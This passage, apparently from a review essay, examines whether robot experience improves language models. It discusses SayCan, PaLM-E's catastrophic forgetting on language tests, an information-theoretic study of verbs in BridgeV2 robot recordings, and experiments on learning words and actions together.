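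With the filter, human judges accepted 84 per cent of SayCan's plans for 101 instructions, compared with 67 per cent when the system used only the language model's scores. The biggest gain, from 18 to 64 per cent, was on 11 instructions that tested whether the system took account of the current state of the robot and the room. On 15 instructions that spelled out what to do, the judges accepted 93 per cent of plans with or without the filter. Ahn and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether a robot's experience could improve the language model itself.

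### From a pretrained model to a robot

In a vision-language-action model, training on robot data does change the network that processes the words. Engineers usually build one in four steps:

1. They start with a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text, mostly from the internet.
2. They collect recordings of robot arms, often steered by people, and pair each with an instruction such as "put the corn into the pot".
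3. They turn the movements into tokens. In one common dataset, BridgeV2, each moment of movement consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation, and one for whether it is open or closed. The simplest method divides the range of each number into, say, 256 intervals and gives each interval a token.
4. They train the network to predict the next action token from the images and the instruction, much as it learned to predict the next word. Software then turns the predicted tokens back into movements.

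Models that produce continuous movements instead of tokens also usually start from a pretrained network. *PhysBrain* (2025) credits two early systems, RT-1 and RT-2, with showing that manipulation improves with more robot data and with pretrained knowledge of pictures and language.

When such a robot puts a carrot on a plate as instructed, it may not have learned what "carrot" and "plate" mean by handling them. Its network could probably match both words to pictures before it had any robot data. Li and colleagues point out that the language in many of these systems mainly identifies an object and its destination, and a network can often work out both from the image. The network then needs robot data only to learn how to move the object there.

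A model can also succeed at a task by learning accidental patterns in its training data, as some of the navigation agents did. The survey *Embodied Language Learning* (Amin and Rayz, 2024) therefore recommends testing models on new words whose meaning depends on action. One earlier study gave its agent made-up labels, but most of them named concepts that required only sight. *Position* (2026) argues that nobody can verify whether vision-language-action models reason about the physical world at all.

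To find out whether robot training taught a model anything about words, researchers need to test its language before and after. Amin and Rayz found that few had done so. PaLM-E was the main exception. Gato, an early system that could produce both text and robot movements, reportedly wrote poorly, and RT-2's developers didn't test the full range of one version's language after training.

### What PaLM-E forgot

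Driess, Xia and colleagues (*PaLM-E*, 2023) started with PaLM, the same language model that SayCan used. They added an encoder that turns images into vectors like those PaLM uses for words, so that a picture could appear in the middle of a sentence. PaLM-E produces text, so to control a robot it writes a step such as "pick up the sponge", and a separate network moves the arm.

The researchers trained three sizes of PaLM-E on a mixture of pictures, text and robot data, then compared each with the original PaLM on 21 language tests. Four tests required the model to produce an answer, and 17 tested understanding. One of the 17, PIQA, is about everyday physics, such as whether to pour boiled butter into a jar or onto a plate. The table shows average scores before and after the training.

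| Size of PaLM | Producing answers | Understanding | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32.4 → 4.1 | 64.7 → 55.0 | 76.1 → 68.1 |
| 62 billion | 47.8 → 18.4 | 72.3 → 69.2 | 80.9 → 78.2 |
| 540 billion | 53.8 → 51.7 | 78.2 → 78.5 | 83.9 → 84.9 |

The smallest model lost 87 per cent of its score for producing answers, and the largest lost about 4 per cent. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. It happens when training on a new task changes weights that an old task depended on.

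If handling objects improved a model's understanding of words for them, we would expect its PIQA score to rise. The two smaller models' scores fell. The largest model's score rose by one point, but its changes on the other tests of understanding ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 2.5, so the one-point rise is weak evidence of improvement.

The forgetting doesn't show that robot data damages language, either. Only 8.9 per cent of the training mixture came from robots. More than half came from one collection of web images with text, and about half a per cent was plain text from Wikipedia. The models may have forgotten language because they were trained on so little plain text. Language scores for a version trained on the same mixture without the robot data would have separated the two explanations, but Driess and colleagues didn't give any.

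They also tried freezing PaLM's weights and training only the encoder. This prevented all forgetting but also kept PaLM from learning anything. Amin and Rayz make the same point about two other systems with frozen language models.

Letting training change PaLM, instead of keeping it frozen, had mixed effects on how well the smallest PaLM-E answered questions about actions. Driess and colleagues scored the answers with a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. The score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 on questions about whether the robot could carry out a given skill in the scene shown, but fell from 0.91 to 0.77 on questions about whether an action had succeeded.

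Developers of more recent systems try to prevent forgetting through their choice of training data. *DM0* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict robot actions in the middle stage of its training. To preserve the model's general abilities, its developers keep pictures with text in the training data at that stage, including some from the first stage. *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) argues that robot recordings cover too little of the world to teach broad physical understanding. Its developers turn first-person film of people into questions and answers about objects, space and actions, and train a vision-language model on these. They then adapt the model to robots with a method meant to preserve what it has learned.

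*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* gives a reason for this division of labour. Captions and questions about pictures often include what an object is for or what is likely to happen to it, whereas labels on robot recordings rarely do. Developers therefore have good reason to protect a model's grasp of language while they add control, which is a more modest goal than improving it.

### Do movements carry information about verbs?

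Robot recordings might still hold information about words, even if nobody has yet used it to improve a language model. Li and colleagues looked for this information in *Lost in Reconstruction* (August 2026). A drawer that someone slams may look the same, before and after, as one that someone eases shut. If the difference in movement affects which verb people use, a record of the movement should help predict the verb.

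They took 27,271 recordings from BridgeV2 and extracted the main verb from each instruction, which gave 17 verbs, including "put", "fold", "sweep" and "turn". They then trained small networks to predict the verb from the arm's movements, from the first and last pictures, or from both. They measured how far each kind of input reduced the uncertainty about the verb. If *Y* is the verb and *X* the input,

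*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty before the network receives any input and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is what remains afterwards. The uncertainty at the start was 2.717 bits.

| Input | Information about the verb (bits) |
|---|---|
| Movements only | 1.260 |
| First and last pictures only | 1.483 |
| Both | 1.542 |

The movements added only 0.059 bits to what the pictures provided, which is the difference between the last two rows. About 1.2 of the 1.26 bits in the movements were also available from the two pictures. "Move" and "put" accounted for most of the addition, and they were also by far the most common verbs, together making up 65 per cent of the recordings.

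The result supports only the claim that two still pictures leave out something about how people use verbs. It doesn't show that a learner needs the motor commands, because the comparison didn't include video. A video of the arm would show its path, its speed and when the gripper closed, which is most of what the seven numbers record.

The numbers also include no measurement of the force a hand would feel, only commands for movement and for the gripper. A network trained on them would therefore have trouble learning "heavy", much like the visitor who could only walk round the two boxes.

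The second half of the study used language to improve the robot's actions. To save space, many systems compress short stretches of movement into a few codes, chosen so that software can reconstruct the movement accurately. Li and colleagues found that such codes lose information about verbs, so they also required that a language model with frozen weights be able to work out the instruction from the codes.

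The new codes corresponded more closely to verbs. When one code occurred, the verb was "flip" 98 per cent of the time. Another code grouped together recordings of turning, including some with the instruction "lever vertical to front", which doesn't contain the word "turn". A small vision-language-action model trained with these codes succeeded in 69 of 96 attempts at four simulated tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel. It succeeded in 41 when trained with the same kind of codes made without the language requirement, even though those codes reconstructed the movements slightly more accurately.

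This is a large improvement, though it comes from one small model in simulation. The robot learned from language which differences between movements matter. The language model learned nothing, and the researchers discarded it once the codes were ready. *Physical Words* (2026) describes a similar idea, linking basic action verbs to a robot model's predictions of what will happen next.

### Learning from simulated experience

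A simulator can supply far more experience than a real robot arm, so it may be a better source of data for improving a language model. PIGLeT is the clearest case of simulator data helping with a language task, but a separate dynamics model supplied the physics, and the test was about objects in the same simulator. Amin and Rayz praise the idea of removing words such as "mug" from the language model's training text, as PIGLeT's researchers did, but point out that it is expensive because researchers have to retrain the model from scratch.

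They propose a stricter standard. After training on experience, a language model should do better than it did before on ordinary language tests, questions about physical events, and figurative language. They note that many metaphors borrow from physical experience, as when people call two similar ideas "close", so a model that benefited from moving objects might also handle such phrases better.

A gain would need a further check, because any extra training can change a model's scores. Researchers could compare the model with a second copy trained on shuffled outcomes, like the control Ma and colleagues used.

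### Learning words and movements together

Other researchers avoid the problem of forgetting by starting with a model that knows no language. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on recordings of a robot arm handling coloured blocks, each paired with a sentence such as "grasp red" or "put green on blue". The network learned to predict the camera images, the arm's joint movements and the words of the sentence. A short vector linked each sentence to its movements, so learning about one affected the other.

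The five colours and eight actions made 40 combinations. The researchers left some combinations out of training and tested whether the network could, for example, move a green block left after learning to move other blocks left and to do other things with green ones. They repeated the experiment with smaller vocabularies, down to three colours and three actions.

Tinker and colleagues, from the same laboratory, report that the network did better on new combinations when it had learned more words. When about 80 per cent of the combinations were in the training data, success rose from 57 per cent with the smallest vocabulary to 71 per cent with the largest. With only 40 per cent, the network did poorly whatever its vocabulary size. When it failed, it usually produced a sensible movement for the wrong colour or the wrong action. Vocabulary size didn't affect how well it coped with new positions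 of the blocks.

The network represented similar actions with similar vectors. The vectors for grasping lay between those for moving and those for stacking, and with a large vocabulary this arrangement was much the same for every colour. That is good evidence that the network had learned "left" and "green" as separate, reusable parts. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the arrangement to the influence of movement on language.

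The study doesn't show that movement was necessary, since it didn't include a network that learned the same sentences from video alone. The network also never acted. It learned from recordings, and the researchers tested its predicted movements without running them on the arm. They expected problems on the arm because an error of one pixel in the network's small images could put the gripper several centimetres off.

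In Tinker's simulation the robot did choose its own actions, and vocabulary size had an even larger effect. Its success on new commands fell from 85 per cent with the largest vocabulary to 29 per cent with the smallest. But the largest vocabulary also came with more training examples. Training always used a third of the possible commands, which was 60 with the largest vocabulary and 16 with the smallest, so each verb appeared in an average of ten training commands instead of four. Some of the improvement may come from training on each word in more commands.

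Tinker and colleagues also swapped the meanings of two commands. To obey "watch magenta pillar", the robot had to go near the green pole, and to obey the command to go near the green pole, it had to watch the magenta pillar. Nine out of ten robots improved at these commands, then got worse, then improved again. When they got worse, they were applying the general rule for "watch" to a case where it didn't hold, like a child who says "went", then "goed", then "went" again. This is further evidence that the robots had learned rules for words. But networks that learn the past tense of English verbs, with no body or surroundings, go through the same stages, so the pattern isn't a sign of learning through action.

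### Should interaction come before language?

These small robots learn words and actions at the same time, while most commercial systems start with language. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (July 2026), Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues argued for a third order, in which an agent first learns how the world works by interacting with it and then attaches words. They think animals and children learn this way.

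One of their examples is the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To carry it out, a robot must predict what different movements would do to the cup. In their view, a person who hears "fragile" connects the word to earlier experience of handling things. A robot that starts from text lacks this connection, and its developers have to add it later with images and robot data.

They support this with five systems in animal brains, including those for finding affordances, exploring, and distinguishing the effects of the animal's own actions from other events. When an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the command to the senses, which helps it discount changes it caused. A network that only receives observations has no such command to copy.

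This is good evidence that animals can learn much about the world without language. It is weaker evidence on whether language needs that knowledge first, because most of the animals have no language to test. In one of the examples, experience also plays a limited role, since the cells that help a rat track its position are largely wired up before it explores, and moving about mainly adjusts them. Evolution produced that wiring, and engineers might give a machine something equivalent by other means, including training on text.

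Pezzulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the order found in nature is essential or an accident of evolution, and that active and passive learners may form similar representations of some things, such as space. They also suggest that language may dominate AI partly because text is plentiful and suits current computers, while experience takes a lot of time and resources to process.

Evidence for the opposing case comes from robots that benefited from learning language first. Driess and colleagues gave PaLM-E numbers describing the blocks on a table and asked for a plan to grasp one or stack two. With three to five blocks, as in training, a version that had never learned any language did as well as one built on PaLM. With eight blocks, the version built on PaLM produced correct plans for 91 per cent of the grasping tasks and 89 per cent of the stacking tasks, while the version without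 language training did so for 25 and 7 per cent. The test used no pictures, so the advantage must have come from text. SayCan also planned better with PaLM, getting 84 per cent of its instructions right, compared with 70 per cent with a smaller language model.

In both cases the system had to choose steps described in words, and other software moved the arm. The results show that knowledge from text helps a robot decide what to do, but not that it helps with the movement itself. Language is also not the only possible starting point, since V-JEPA 2 first learned from video without text and then learned control.

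None of these experiments uses the same data to compare training on text first with training on robot recordings first. Researchers could train one network in each order and test both on requests about fragile cups. Long training on text could erase what the robot-first network had learned about handling cups, the reverse of PaLM-E's problem.
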